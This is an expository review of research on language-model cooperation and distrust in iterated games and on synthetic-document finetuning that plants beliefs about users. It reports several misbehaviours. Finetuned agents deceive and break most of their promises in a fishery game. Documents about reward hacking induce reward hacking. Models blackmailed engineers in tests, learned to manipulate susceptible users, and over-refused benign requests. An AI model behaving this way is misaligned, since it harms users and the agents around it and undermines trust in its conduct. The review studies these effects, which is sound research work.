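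The rates also combine results from different games. One is the El Farol bar problem, where players decide whether to go to a bar that is worth visiting only if it isn't crowded, and going is hardly a betrayal of anyone.

The known last round has a limited direct effect on the averages. Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation fell from 54% in round nine to zero in round ten, which lowers its average after a partner's cooperation. But in a ten-round game the last round is only one of the nine that follow a partner's move, and excluding it would raise Gemini 3 Flash's forgiveness rate from 0.3% to about 0.34% at most. The announced ending could still have discouraged forgiveness in earlier rounds, because it limits how long renewed cooperation can last.

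### After one defection, and after two

Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, avoided the pooling problem by telling each model what had happened in the previous round and asking for its next move, 50 times for each possible outcome. After a single round in which the partner had exploited them, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-5 defected in every trial, while Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in 13 of the 50.

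The models behaved quite differently after mutual defection. Claude Sonnet 4 cooperated in all 50 trials, Llama in 28, Gemini in 21 and GPT-4o in none. Affonso's forgiveness rate combines mutual defection with cases where only the partner defected, because the partner has defected in both.

Claude Sonnet 4 defects after being exploited and cooperates after any other outcome. It gets out of mutual defection in one round. If one of two copies defects by mistake, they take turns defecting until another mistake occurs, because the victim retaliates just as the offender returns to cooperating, which makes the offender the next victim. Against a steady defector, its payoff alternates between 0 and 1, as Pavlov's does.

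Claude Sonnet 4 was less forgiving when it saw a longer record. When Pal and colleagues showed it the last two rounds instead of one, it defected even after a round of mutual cooperation if the partner had exploited it in the round before that. The other four models cooperated in that situation. Liu and colleagues found that post-trained models in general became less cooperative with more history. This may partly explain why the newer Claude models in Affonso's games, which saw the full record, so rarely cooperated after a defection.

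The two studies got very different results for Llama 3.3 70B. After its partner cooperated, the model cooperated in 14.3% of rounds in Affonso's study and in 99 of 100 trials in Pal and colleagues'. Affonso let models write out their reasoning, used more random sampling, changed the names of the options from trial to trial and pooled results from ten games. Pal and colleagues used one game and allowed only a single letter as the answer. Any of these differences could explain the gap, which is too large for either figure to be treated as a property of the model alone.

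There is little evidence on how language models respond when a partner changes its behaviour. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025), opponents switched strategy in the middle of a game. Models took an average of 3.7 rounds to adapt and people took 5.4, but the paper elsewhere describes the models as slower than people, and the study had only ten human participants. Some opponents switched from defecting to cooperating, but the paper discusses only those that became less cooperative.

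Models asked to write a complete strategy in advance also have trouble with mistakes. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four models write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, then simulated populations in which the more successful types spread until only one remained. With strategies by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and equal numbers of each type at the start, the aggressive type took over in 2% of runs when no moves went wrong and in 24% when a tenth of them did.

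### What talking changes

In most of these games, the players can't explain their moves. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026), copies of Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, played 30-round prisoner's dilemmas in which the computer reversed a tenth of all moves. In one game where the agents couldn't communicate, an agent defected in round 6 to test its partner. The two then retaliated out of step, and from round 20 both defected until the end.

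When agents could send a message after each round, their probability of returning to cooperation after mutual defection rose from 0.09 to 0.22. If these probabilities are the same in every round, an agent would take an average of about 4.5 rounds to try cooperating again, down from about 11. In one game, an agent announced a defection and said it hoped for cooperation afterwards, and both agents were cooperating two rounds later.

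The researchers told these agents only to earn points, and the agents broke just 1.1% of their promises to cooperate. Agents instructed to deceive broke 84%. In the two-player game, deceivers did badly because their partners stopped cooperating with them. In simulated populations based on the same games, allowing messages eliminated the deceivers.

The result reversed in a four-player game where agents either harvested apples or cleaned up for everyone's benefit. When agents could exchange messages, a deceiver playing with three agents told to be benevolent earned 7.13 points a round, compared with 3.76 without messages. Each of the other three fell from 2.14 to 1.38. They couldn't withhold the benefits of cleaning from the deceiver alone, so they couldn't punish it without punishing each other.

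Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, tested apologies with more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They told two copies of the same model how the last round had gone and asked each whether it wanted to apologise. They then showed each copy the other's answer and asked for its next move. In a second experiment, an agent that apologised could also take over some of its partner's penalty points. The table covers cases where one agent had exploited the other and then apologised.

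| Model | Offender cooperates next | Victim cooperates next | Both cooperate after compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 3 of 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 29 of 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 8 of 8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 1 of 30 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's results are the most surprising. In Affonso's games it cooperated after a defection once in 243 rounds, but in Ufeoshi's it did so 46% of the time after an apology. The apology may not explain the whole difference, because the prompts also differed. Affonso's announced the final round and contained the full history, while Ufeoshi's described at most two rounds and named the game. But if the model had a fixed disposition never to forgive, it wouldn't have cooperated after an apology.

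The study can't show that apologising works, because the agents chose when to apologise. The agents Claude had defected against cooperated 76% of the time after an apology and 46% of the time without one. However, Claude was also much more likely to apologise when the record showed that both agents had apologised the time before, so a friendlier history could explain both the apology and the cooperation. Gemini and GPT-5.5 apologised almost every time they had defected, so there are too few cases without an apology for a comparison.

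Compensation has the same problem. Gemini's partners always cooperated after receiving a payment and often defected after an apology alone, as one would expect if paying makes an apology credible. Claude showed the opposite pattern, with both copies cooperating in 9 of 16 cases without payment but only 3 of 14 with it. The samples are small. Claude also confused the options in at least one exchange, describing mutual defection as cooperation, so some of its apparent broken promises may be errors.

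An agent can also apologise when it was the one exploited, as Mistral did in every such trial. In the 30 trials without any earlier history, both copies apologised, which suggested that they would cooperate, but then both defected.

### How a wrong reading of the partner takes hold

In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube studied how a model reasons between reading the record of play and choosing a move. They had a 14-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning play 250 games of 30 rounds against five fixed strategies. After each sentence of reasoning, they stopped the model and measured the probability it gave to each possible type of opponent and to each move. Changes in its estimate of the opponent tended to come before changes in its choice of move. These estimates are a more direct measure of distrust than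 a forgiveness rate, because they show what the model expects of its opponent.

The expectation was often wrong when the partner played tit-for-tat. As rounds of mutual defection accumulated, the model increasingly classified its partner as one that always defects, and it kept defecting. In almost half of the rounds against tit-for-tat, it finished with the wrong answer, though in 94.6% of those cases it had reached the right one earlier in its reasoning. It also expressed doubt less often as the game went on, whether or not it was right.

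Part of this error was unavoidable. The model saw only the last ten rounds, and after ten rounds of mutual defection a tit-for-tat player and a steady defector have identical records. The model could have told them apart by cooperating once and watching the reply, but its belief that the partner always defects made that look pointless. People who distrust strangers miss evidence in the same way. The model had also helped produce the misleading record, since the tit-for-tat player was only copying its defections.

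Once the model had correctly identified a partner as an unconditional cooperator, it usually began to defect. In one game, it began defecting in round 8 and continued for the remaining 23 rounds.

Newer models can distrust an honest partner even when no one has defected before. *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) placed four agents in a game with four rooms, one of them deadly. The study used eight models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. One agent knew which room was deadly, and the other three didn't know that anyone had been told. When the informed agent gave an honest warning, the others often challenged it, and those that did entered the deadly room twice as often as those that didn't.

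The agents had reason to be suspicious of warnings. Food was worth more to an agent that had a room to itself, so a false warning would have been a good way to keep rivals out, and Casey and colleagues classed the informed agent's behaviour as deceptive in 73% of games. But that figure includes agents who kept quiet, so the share of warnings that were false, which the agents needed to estimate, could be much lower.

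### From the game to the user

Much has been written about the prisoner's dilemma, and models recognise it without being told its name. *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which researchers flipped the payoffs of an unnamed version. GPT-4o never opened with defection under the normal payoffs. Under the flipped payoffs, it did so 70% of the time when it answered directly and 35% of the time when it reasoned first. In its reasoning, it identified the game and replaced some of the payoffs it had been given with the usual ones. Neutral labels for the moves, which Affonso and Pal both used, may therefore do little to stop a model from reciting what it has read about tit-for-tat.

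Instructions also easily change how the models play. When Pal and colleagues added the sentence "Exploit the other agent as much as possible", all five models switched to defecting almost every time. With "Be a saint", four of the five always cooperated. A deployed assistant is given far longer instructions, which usually include being helpful to the person it is talking to.

A model's cooperation rate is only loosely related even to its behavior in other games. Affonso found that models with high cooperation rates didn't demand less in bargaining games. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in about 20% of rounds but scored 0.59 on a trust index that runs from 0 to 1, close to the 0.66 of Claude Opus 4.5, which cooperated in 70%. GPT-5 Nano was low on both measures. If a model's cooperation rate doesn't predict how it bargains over tokens, the rate is a weak guide to how the model treats a customer who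 says her parcel never arrived.

The findings about interpretation are more likely to carry over to assistants because they don't depend on payoffs. GPT-4 resumed cooperation when its prompt supplied an innocent explanation for a defection, and the model that mistook tit-for-tat for steady defection was misinterpreting a reaction to its own moves. An assistant could make the same mistake when a user becomes insistent after it refuses a reasonable request.

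A direct test would put the defection into an ordinary conversation. Early on, a simulated user would make a false claim to get a refund, and the assistant would learn that it was false. The user would then explain the mistake, apologise or say nothing about it, before making a reasonable request that the assistant couldn't verify. The forgiveness rate would be how often the assistant helped, compared with conversations without the false claim. Running the same models through the prisoner's dilemma would show whether those that forgive in the game also forgive users.

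## What models learn about their users from training text

Models can come to expect bad faith from users through training text as well as through conversations. Developers publish reports on how people use and misuse their assistants, journalists write about the best tricks for misusing them, and some of this text will probably be used to train later models. A model trained on it could expect bad faith from users in its very first conversation, based entirely on accounts of other people.

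*Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) tested whether descriptions of users change how a model treats people. A social prior is a model's expectation about its users' intentions before it has evidence about a particular user, like the wary agent's 50% in the missing-parcel example.

### Planting a belief with documents

The researchers used a method called synthetic-document finetuning. One language model writes thousands of documents, such as news articles and research papers, that take some claim for granted. A second model then trains on them by predicting the next word, as it did in its original training on ordinary text. The documents assert the claim but don't demonstrate the behaviour the researchers test later.

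In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found that training a model on documents that assert a claim often gives it what looks like a genuine belief, though not always. To see what made the method work, they took poor documents and improved one feature at a time. Consistency and direct repetition of the claim helped a great deal. Realism mattered much less, and the apparent credibility of the sources made little difference.

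Models believe a claim less firmly when it appears only in the prompt. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) found that models gave up such beliefs more easily under push-back than models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact. An assistant might get this push-back from a customer who insists that she is honest.

### Four accounts of the same people

Kumar and colleagues compiled 1,625 scenarios from public usage reports by OpenAI and Anthropic, covering 189 kinds of user. In one, a product manager uses an assistant to draft a strategy document. A language model wrote an outline for each article, with a blank for the person's purpose, and then completed it in four ways:

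- In the prosocial version, the manager wants the product to work for people with severe motor impairments.
- In the self-advancing version, she wants to improve her standing and have her ideas adopted.
- In the task-instrumental version, she needs a finished document to meet a project milestone.
- In the antisocial version, she wants to deceive executives into a budget increase and leave the engineers with impossible deadlines.

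Each article also presents the motive it describes as the main one among AI users in general. The four versions have the same task, genre and names, and roughly the same length. Each corpus has 12,358 training documents, or about 11 million words. The researchers trained three copies of Qwen3-32B, an open model, on each corpus.

Copies trained on the antisocial corpus endorsed its account of users in 98% of answers, compared with 7% for the original model. The shift persisted when a message told them that their recent training had been false. The researchers also found a direction in the original model's internal activity that separates true statements from false ones. Each trained copy represented its own corpus's account as truer than the other three accounts along this direction.

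On a questionnaire scored from 1 to 5, the antisocial copies' trust in AI users fell from 3.67 to 1.00. Their trust in people in general also fell, from 4.00 to 1.67, although the documents were about AI users.

### Sending money to people and to a device

The model played the trustor in the trust game, starting with $10. The table shows the average amount it sent after seeing a record of ten earlier exchanges between its partner and other people. The partner had returned substantial sums in a reciprocal record and very little in an exploitative one.

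| Partner and record | Original model | Prosocial copies | Antisocial copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, reciprocal | $6.21 | $8.60 | $7.26 |
| AI user, reciprocal | $5.99 | $8.60 | $3.66 |
| Person, exploitative | $3.93 | $4.30 | $0.08 |
| Random device, reciprocal | $5.13 | $8.90 | $8.98 |
| Random device, exploitative | $3.64 | $5.40 | $7.19 |

After the same exploitative record, the antisocial copies sent $0.08 when a person decided the return and $7.19 when a random device did. Their caution was therefore specific to people, and it was correct, since a player who wants to keep its money should send nothing to a partner with that record. Sending the $7.19 was the costly choice, though some of it may have been generosity, because the other participant kept whatever the device didn't return.

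The second row is better evidence of unfair distrust. An AI user received about half as much as a person with an identical good record. But the antisocial copies expected the AI user to return about $15 if they sent the full $10, about as much as the prosocial copies did. A low expectation therefore doesn't explain the smaller payment.

The prosocial copies failed in the opposite way. They sent nothing after three exploitative exchanges but $4.30 after ten, even though the longer record contained the shorter one. Kumar and colleagues note that favourable priors may not be better. But the original model sent $3.93 after the same ten exchanges, so prosocial training probably didn't cause most of this weakness.

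Training on accounts of exploitation lowered the amount the model expected to get back from an unfamiliar AI user but raised the amount it sent. With no record of the user, the original model sent $0.42 and expected $10.60 back if it sent $10, while the antisocial copies sent $3.01 and expected $7.04 back. The prosocial copies, which are a fairer comparison because they went through the same kind of training, sent more than the antisocial copies. The games therefore show that the content of the documents matters, but not that reading about exploitation makes a model less willing to send money to strangers than it was before.

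### More suspicious and less safe

Requests for help are closer to an assistant's normal work. Kumar and colleagues took 300 tasks, each written in benign, ambiguous and malicious versions, and asked the models to judge the user's intent. The antisocial copies attributed negative intent to 78% of the benign requests, while no other model exceeded 2%.

The researchers then put five earlier requests from the same fictional user before each new one. In one pair of histories, a college instructor wanted a lesson outline either to help students with different levels of preparation or to give her class an edge over neighbouring ones. When the new request was ambiguous, an exploitative history led to more negative judgements than a prosocial one, by 9 percentage points in the original model and by 26 to 29 points in every trained copy except the antisocial ones. The type of history made no difference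 in the antisocial copies, which judged 99% of these requests negatively even without a history, though a prosocial history had plenty of room to lower that rate. This is the study's clearest case of cynicism, because the expectation was too low and didn't respond to evidence.

The suspicion didn't make the antisocial copies safer. The researchers scored each response from 0 for refusal to 1 for direct help:

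| Type of request | Original model | Antisocial copies |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Malicious | 0.03 | 0.27 |

The antisocial copies helped slightly less with harmless requests and far more with harmful ones. They also helped more with malicious requests when the user's history was exploitative than when it was prosocial, by 0.24 on the same scale. The documents presented exploitation as the normal use of an assistant, which may have made helping with it seem normal too.

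The training also changed the models' own conduct. On a personality test, the antisocial copies chose Machiavellian answers 96% of the time, up from 22%. Another model rated their alignment based on their answers to eight open-ended prompts, and their average rating fell from 84 to 23 out of 100.

The effect on other agents was clearest in a simulated fishery. Five agents share a lake of 100 tons of fish, and whatever they leave doubles each month, up to 100 tons. If each takes 10 tons a month, the lake always refills. Five copies of the original model kept the fishery going for 12 months in all five runs. When an antisocial copy replaced one of them, none of 15 groups lasted that long, and the average was 3.7 months. With a prosocial copy instead, 14 of 15 groups lasted all 12 months.

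The antisocial agent had learned to expect bad faith, but it was the only agent that acted in bad faith. It privately planned to mislead the others in the first month of every run, and later broke 82% of its promises about its next catch. In one run it chose 12 tons because the excess could pass for an oversight, then told the group it "didn't mean to throw everything off balance". In another, all four partners had taken exactly their fair share, but the agent still wrote in its notes for the next month that the participants' main goal was to gain an unfair edge. It called this the "central regularity" of the environment, a phrase from the description used to generate its training documents.

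Groups of only prosocial copies reached month 12 in just 6 of 15 runs, a worse record than the original model's. Training on documents had caused some models to write article-like text instead of usable moves. The researchers gave every model in the fishery the same short training in tool use, which partly fixed the problem. Some of the collapses may therefore reflect damaged skills as well as changed beliefs.

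### Which part of the text mattered

Accounts of people misusing AI also tend to describe the AI that helped them, so the antisocial copies might have been imitating a badly behaved assistant. To test this, Kumar and colleagues wrote a second antisocial corpus that left out most descriptions of how assistants behave. Models trained on it still endorsed the claim about users and ruined the fishery. But they sent $7.25 to an AI user with a good record, nearly as much as the $7.95 they sent to a person, so the unfair treatment of AI users in the earlier trust game depended on details of the first corpus.

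Another set of copies was trained on text about misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Only 8% of their answers endorsed the antisocial account of users. Of the 15 fishery groups that included one of these agents, 5 survived. In their private notes, these agents never planned to mislead the others.

The antisocial copies may have ruined the fishery because their training made them behave worse in general, with their beliefs about users playing only a small part. The antisocial corpus cut the models' alignment rating to 23, while the text about misaligned AI barely changed it, leaving it at about 85. Earlier research found that training on a narrow kind of bad material, such as insecure computer code, can make a model misbehave broadly. Separating the two explanations would require a model with an equally low alignment rating but without those beliefs about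 users.

Negative tone is easier to rule out as the main cause. The researchers wrote a corpus of misfortunes that were nobody's fault, such as a late frost that destroyed an orchard's blossom. A model trained on it didn't adopt the antisocial claims or see bad intent in ordinary requests. But it sent less money than the original model, so small payments alone are weak evidence of distrust. The fishery test didn't work for this model because the model answered with long stories of misfortune, often without naming a catch.

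A further experiment diluted the antisocial documents with ordinary web text. When they made up 1% of the training tokens, the units of text a model processes, endorsement of the antisocial claim was 64%, compared with 13% for web text alone. That 1% was about 130 documents, each seen roughly three times. The amounts sent followed the share of antisocial documents less closely. The antisocial copies sent an unfamiliar person $4.38 at 1% and $3.51 at 100%. The 1% was a share of a short final round of training, in which every antisocial document supported the same claim, so the result doesn't show what 1% of a model's entire training text would do, especially if other documents contradicted the claim.

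### What failed on a second model

Kumar and colleagues repeated the training on OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, another open model. The beliefs shifted again, and again no fishery group with a single antisocial agent survived. The antisocial copies also sent less to an unfamiliar person ($1.10) than the prosocial copies ($3.40) or the original model ($2.30), a cleaner result than Qwen's.

Other findings didn't carry over:

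- The antisocial copies expected slightly more money back than the prosocial ones, $13.20 compared with $12.60.
- After an exploitative record, the antisocial copies sent $1.50 to a person and $3.50 to the device, a much smaller gap than Qwen's. The prosocial copies sent the device $6.50, so the antisocial copies were no longer the more generous ones towards it.
- All 15 groups of five prosocial agents exhausted the lake, and only 7 of 15 groups survived with one prosocial replacement. The original OLMo was unreliable too, lasting the full year in 3 of 5 runs.

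The paper gives no OLMo figures for attributed intent or for help with malicious requests, so the results most relevant to ordinary users come only from Qwen. Both models have about 32 billion parameters, and the effects may be weaker or stronger in larger models.

### What survives later training

Kumar and colleagues started with finished chat models and tested most of them right after training them on the documents. Developers normally train a model on text first and then teach it to be an assistant. Studies of text about AI behaviour give some idea of what a model keeps from that text after the assistant training.

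In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying the text about AI in their training data. They then gave each model thousands of scenarios and asked it to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. The first column covers scenarios matched to the added documents, and the second covers scenarios for which the researchers wrote no documents.

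| Training text | Misaligned choices, matched scenarios | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples had a much larger effect than adding bad ones, and only the good examples changed answers in the unmatched scenarios. After assistant training, the model trained on extra stories of misaligned AI chose misaligned actions less often than the one trained on ordinary text. The benefit of the good stories lasted. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on them chose misaligned actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

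Tice and colleagues found that some bad text inserted late in training left a lasting increase in misaligned choices. Other research reviewed in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) suggests that what a model learns early is more resistant to later fine-tuning, so the effect of timing remains unsettled. Cost also limited Tice and colleagues to one training run per condition, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

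In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on documents claiming that Claude often games its tasks to score well. In the largest model, such behaviour rose from 4.7% to 9.1%. In a smaller model, assistant training like that used for real products removed almost all of the increase in the worst behaviour but left slight increases in milder kinds. In a separate experiment, models whose reward-seeking had nearly vanished picked it up more strongly when later training rewarded it if they had first been trained on those documents. A model's low opinion of its users could fade in the same way and return under the wrong incentives, but nobody has tested this.

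### From reports of misuse to the next model

Kumar and colleagues write that "a feedback loop is forming" in which people use AI, reports describe that use, and the next models are trained on those reports. Their experiments support one part of this claim, that text about users can change a model's beliefs and simulated behaviour. The rest is partly plausible and partly conjecture.

Developers will probably train models on some real reports of misuse, but these cover only the accounts that investigators caught. The artificial corpora went much further, claiming in thousands of consistent documents that most people use AI to exploit others. A model might still infer from many vivid real cases that misuse is common, as people sometimes do. Testing this would require training on real reports mixed with accounts of ordinary use in realistic proportions. Slocum's results suggest that the effect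 would be weaker, because real text repeats the claim less directly and often contradicts it.

*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) conjectures that evidence about today's AI systems will shape what the next generation expects of itself. It notes that expert discussion dwells on jailbreaking, or tricking a model into breaking its rules. An account of a jailbreak also describes a user acting in bad faith, so the same text could teach a model about its users as well as itself.

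There is little sign so far that such text has given leading models a hostile view of users. In an exploratory survey, Kumar and colleagues asked five of them what people mainly use AI for, and all five put legitimate self-advancement first. The survey could easily miss a smaller error, such as expecting 5% of users to be exploitative when the true share is 1%.

Developers can also interrupt the loop by choosing different text or by training the model further. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes such work at Anthropic after models blackmailed engineers in tests built on fictional dilemmas. Developers must first notice the problem, however. Kumar and colleagues point out that standard evaluations usually keep the user the same, so they are unlikely to reveal what a model assumes about users.

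The last link is the model's effect on people, whose lies in response to mistaken refusals might appear in the next report. Kumar's experiments included no human users, so how people would respond to such a model is unknown. They might not notice much at first, because the antisocial copies still scored 0.79 for help with benign requests, even though they judged that most of the people making those requests had bad intentions.

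## Whether a deployed assistant could become entrenched in distrust

Kumar and colleagues gave models a low opinion of users by training them on documents written for that purpose. An assistant in ordinary use might reach a similar opinion without anyone intending it, and then keep it. The argument that this could happen has four premises:

1. The assistant retains something from its dealings with users.
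2. What it retains over-represents bad faith.
3. Its distrust reduces the evidence against itself.
4. Nothing resets it.

A system can become entrenched in distrust only if it meets all four conditions. One that forgets everything treats each user as new, and one with accurate records ends up about as wary as it should be. Past dealings can influence an assistant in several ways, which differ in whom they affect and how long they last.

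| Route | What carries over | Whom it affects later | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation | Everything said so far | The same user | A new conversation |
| Memory across sessions | Notes about the user | The same user | Editing or deleting the notes |
| Further training on user interactions | Changes to the model's weights | Every user | More training, or a replacement model |
| Text used for the next model | What people write about AI use | Every user of the next model | Different text, or later training |

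An assistant that distrusts one person because of an old note may be treating that person unfairly, but it isn't cynical about users in general. Only training can change what it expects of everyone, unless it keeps one set of notes for all its customers, as an agent working for a shop might.

### Within one conversation

Retention is certain here, because a suspect request at the start is still in the prompt when the user later asks for something harmless.

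Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, measured something close to this with nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The study is mainly about a persuasion technique, but in one control the model refused an extreme request and then received a milder question on an unrelated topic. Five models answered that question significantly less often than when it came first in the conversation. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered it more often.

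The drop in the five models may not be suspicion carried over from the refused request, though it looks like it. All nine models also became less willing to answer the next question after Jordan opened with a neutral factual one, which gave no cause for suspicion. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 29.8% of the test questions when they came first and 0.3% after the neutral opening. The test questions also asked for a damning opinion about some institution, which a model might decline to give without doubting the user.

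Kumar's experiment with five earlier requests is more direct evidence that history matters, since even the original model judged ambiguous requests somewhat more harshly after an exploitative history. That shift could well be justified, because past conduct is some evidence about a person.

Current models seem to err towards trust when they have no history with a user. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 115 tasks, each written in benign, ambiguous and malicious versions. The benign versions rarely caused the main problem. With the ambiguous ones, models hardly ever refused outright but often gave unsafe help. Each test was a single message, so it can't show how a refusal affects the rest of a conversation.

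In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) simulated longer exchanges. They took 398 requests that look harmful but have an innocent purpose, such as a marketing student asking how to impersonate a public figure on social media. For each request, they listed the information the user needed, about 18 items on average, and counted how many the model supplied.

| Condition | Needed information supplied, range across 14 models |
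|---|---|
| First reply, purpose not stated | 11–38% |
| First reply, purpose stated | 25–72% |
| Whole conversation, user never explains | 15–50% |
| Whole conversation, user explains | 37–75% |

The models withheld a lot because they misread the user's purpose, and most recovered once the user explained it. Conversations that began with a flat refusal recovered more than those that began with partial help. Most models even supplied more over a whole conversation than when the user stated the purpose at the start. The researchers attribute this to accumulated context, but they count anything supplied in any reply, so a long conversation would tend to score higher anyway.

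They also report that models supplied less than usual after remarks such as "I see, okay", and conclude that a model treats a user who pauses to think as more suspicious than one who argues. A simpler explanation is that "I see, okay" doesn't ask for anything.

People in distress may not have the persistence to explain themselves to a machine that has just refused them. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, surveyed 53 people about refusals in mental-health conversations and interviewed 16 of them. Of the 32 surveyed users, 13 had met a refusal when seeking support. Participants wanted assistants to work out a person's intent with that person, in stages. They also rated a set of refusals on a seven-point scale from harmful to helpful. The average was 3.49 for short-term effects, slightly on the harmful side, and 4.07 for long-term effects, about neutral. Those refusals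 came from news reports and Reddit, where, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge, people mostly share bad experiences.

When a user gives up after a refusal, the model's misreading goes uncorrected. In a system without memory, though, the misreading disappears when the conversation ends. It can seriously harm that user, but it doesn't make the assistant warier of the next one.

### Memory across sessions

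*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all retain information about users between conversations. They usually do this by adding short written notes to the start of later conversations. A typical note records that the user is vegetarian, and a note that the user once lied to get a refund would work the same way.

No study has tested whether such notes exaggerate bad faith, but there is evidence that models make claims about people that go beyond the information they were given. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 models three facts about an invented person and asked for personal content, such as a gift suggestion or a description of the person's apartment. Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of the claims about the person lacked adequate support. Some tasks required invention, since a person's job and hobbies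 don't reveal what their apartment looks like. The rate ranged from 27% on the most concrete task to 59% on the most imaginative.

In a pilot with eight rounds of conversation, most models kept adding inferences to a stored profile. The five that added fastest removed between 0.4% and 5% of their earlier inferences, while two others removed 70–82%. Sun and colleagues call the pilot only suggestive, because they used two invented people and told the models to preserve what they had stored.

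None of the tasks concerned bad intentions, but the same habit could turn the note "asked how to copy a signature" into "dishonest", which rules out an innocent explanation for the request.

In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, beliefs stored in memory made models inappropriately agreeable in a median of 97% of the relevant cases, and irrelevant memories distorted answers in 53%. The researchers searched for cases where models would fail, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. Still, they suggest that an assistant is more likely to flatter a user it remembers than to distrust them.

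An assistant's remembered distrust of a user could persist if it led to refusals, because the user would then have fewer chances to show good faith. Letting users delete the notes about them would break this cycle, but users who did lie have the strongest reason to delete them. For a shop or an insurer, letting users dispute a note would work better than letting them erase it.

### A published trust score

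Bhardwaj (2026), in *SuperLocalMemory*, describes memory software that several AI agents can share, with a score for how far to trust each agent. It rates agents and not users. The formula is still useful, because it is a fully specified example of how a designer might make distrust persist:

new trust = old trust + δ / (1 + 0.01n)

Here δ is the size of the latest signal and n is the number of signals so far. Every agent starts at 1. A verified recall adds 0.015 before the division, while flagged content subtracts 0.03. An agent that falls below 0.3 can no longer write to the shared memory or delete from it.

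A new agent reaches that point after 27 flagged items in a row. If it then behaves perfectly, it needs 78 verified recalls to get back to 1.

Early signals change an agent's score the most. A flagged item lowers the score by 0.03 at the start, by 0.015 after 100 signals and by less than 0.003 after 1,000. An agent with full trust after 1,000 signals could therefore have 288 items flagged in a row before the next one blocked it. A low score becomes just as hard to raise. An agent with a score of 0.1 after 1,000 signals needs 157 verified recalls to reach 0.3.

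The larger penalties don't by themselves create undeserved distrust. With these two signals, the score drifts downwards only if more than a third of items are flagged. An honest agent wrongly flagged 5% of the time would stay near the top.

The greater risk comes from the block on writing, because a blocked agent can't earn the reward for consistent writing, although it may still earn trust through recalls. If a shop applied the same idea to customers and refused all dealings with anyone who scored below 0.3, those customers would have no way to raise their scores. The formula also doesn't account for time, so an agent that stays away for a year returns with the same score.

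Bhardwaj tested a different rule, so the results don't show how this formula performs. Under that rule, an agent's score starts at 0.667 and then roughly follows its share of good signals. After 200 operations, well-behaved agents scored about 0.95 and a steady attacker 0.05. An agent that behaved well for the first 100 operations and then began inserting false content ended at 0.25.

### Training on what users do

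Training is the way an assistant's experience with some users could change how it treats everyone. By late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic were using some consumer conversations for training, depending on users' settings. They collect the data, train a new version, and test it before releasing it.

Whether this teaches distrust depends on what the developer rewards. Training on users' ratings probably has the opposite effect. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, assigned 480 people a benign or malicious motive for making requests and had them rate the replies. The participants preferred full compliance in both cases. A model trained to please them would learn to help everybody, including people who meant harm. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model excessively flattering, and later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings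 had probably contributed.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom rewarded manipulative or harmful replies. The models learned to manipulate those users. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with the rest, which makes the problem hard to notice in average behavior. Extra safety training and automatic filtering helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

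In that study the model acted in bad faith toward its users. But the study also shows that training can teach a model to sort people by small cues and treat each type differently. If training rewarded a model for turning away people who write like attackers, it could also turn away harmless people who write the same way. An overall refusal rate might hide this too. Williams and colleagues didn't test whether this happens.

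Safety training is a more likely source of suspicion than ratings. Developers collect attacks and train models to refuse them, so the training data deliberately over-represents bad faith, much as the insurer's fraud desk saw mostly fraudulent claims. Earlier work cited by Zheng, Morgan and colleagues found that safety training can make models refuse requests they should answer.

Developers know about this problem and test for it, which weakens the premise that nothing resets distrust. When Jordan ran six current models on public collections of safe requests that look unsafe, the older collections no longer caught many mistaken refusals. Distrust that lowered the quality of answers without causing refusals would be harder to find.

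Published text is a slower and less certain route to entrenchment. Reports of misuse may shape the next model's expectations, as the "Social Priors" results suggest. But a model can't cut off contrary evidence by refusing requests, because people would still write about honest uses of AI and about one another. So the premise that distrust reduces the evidence against itself is weak here, even if developers choose slanted text.

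### What a refusal leaves unlearned

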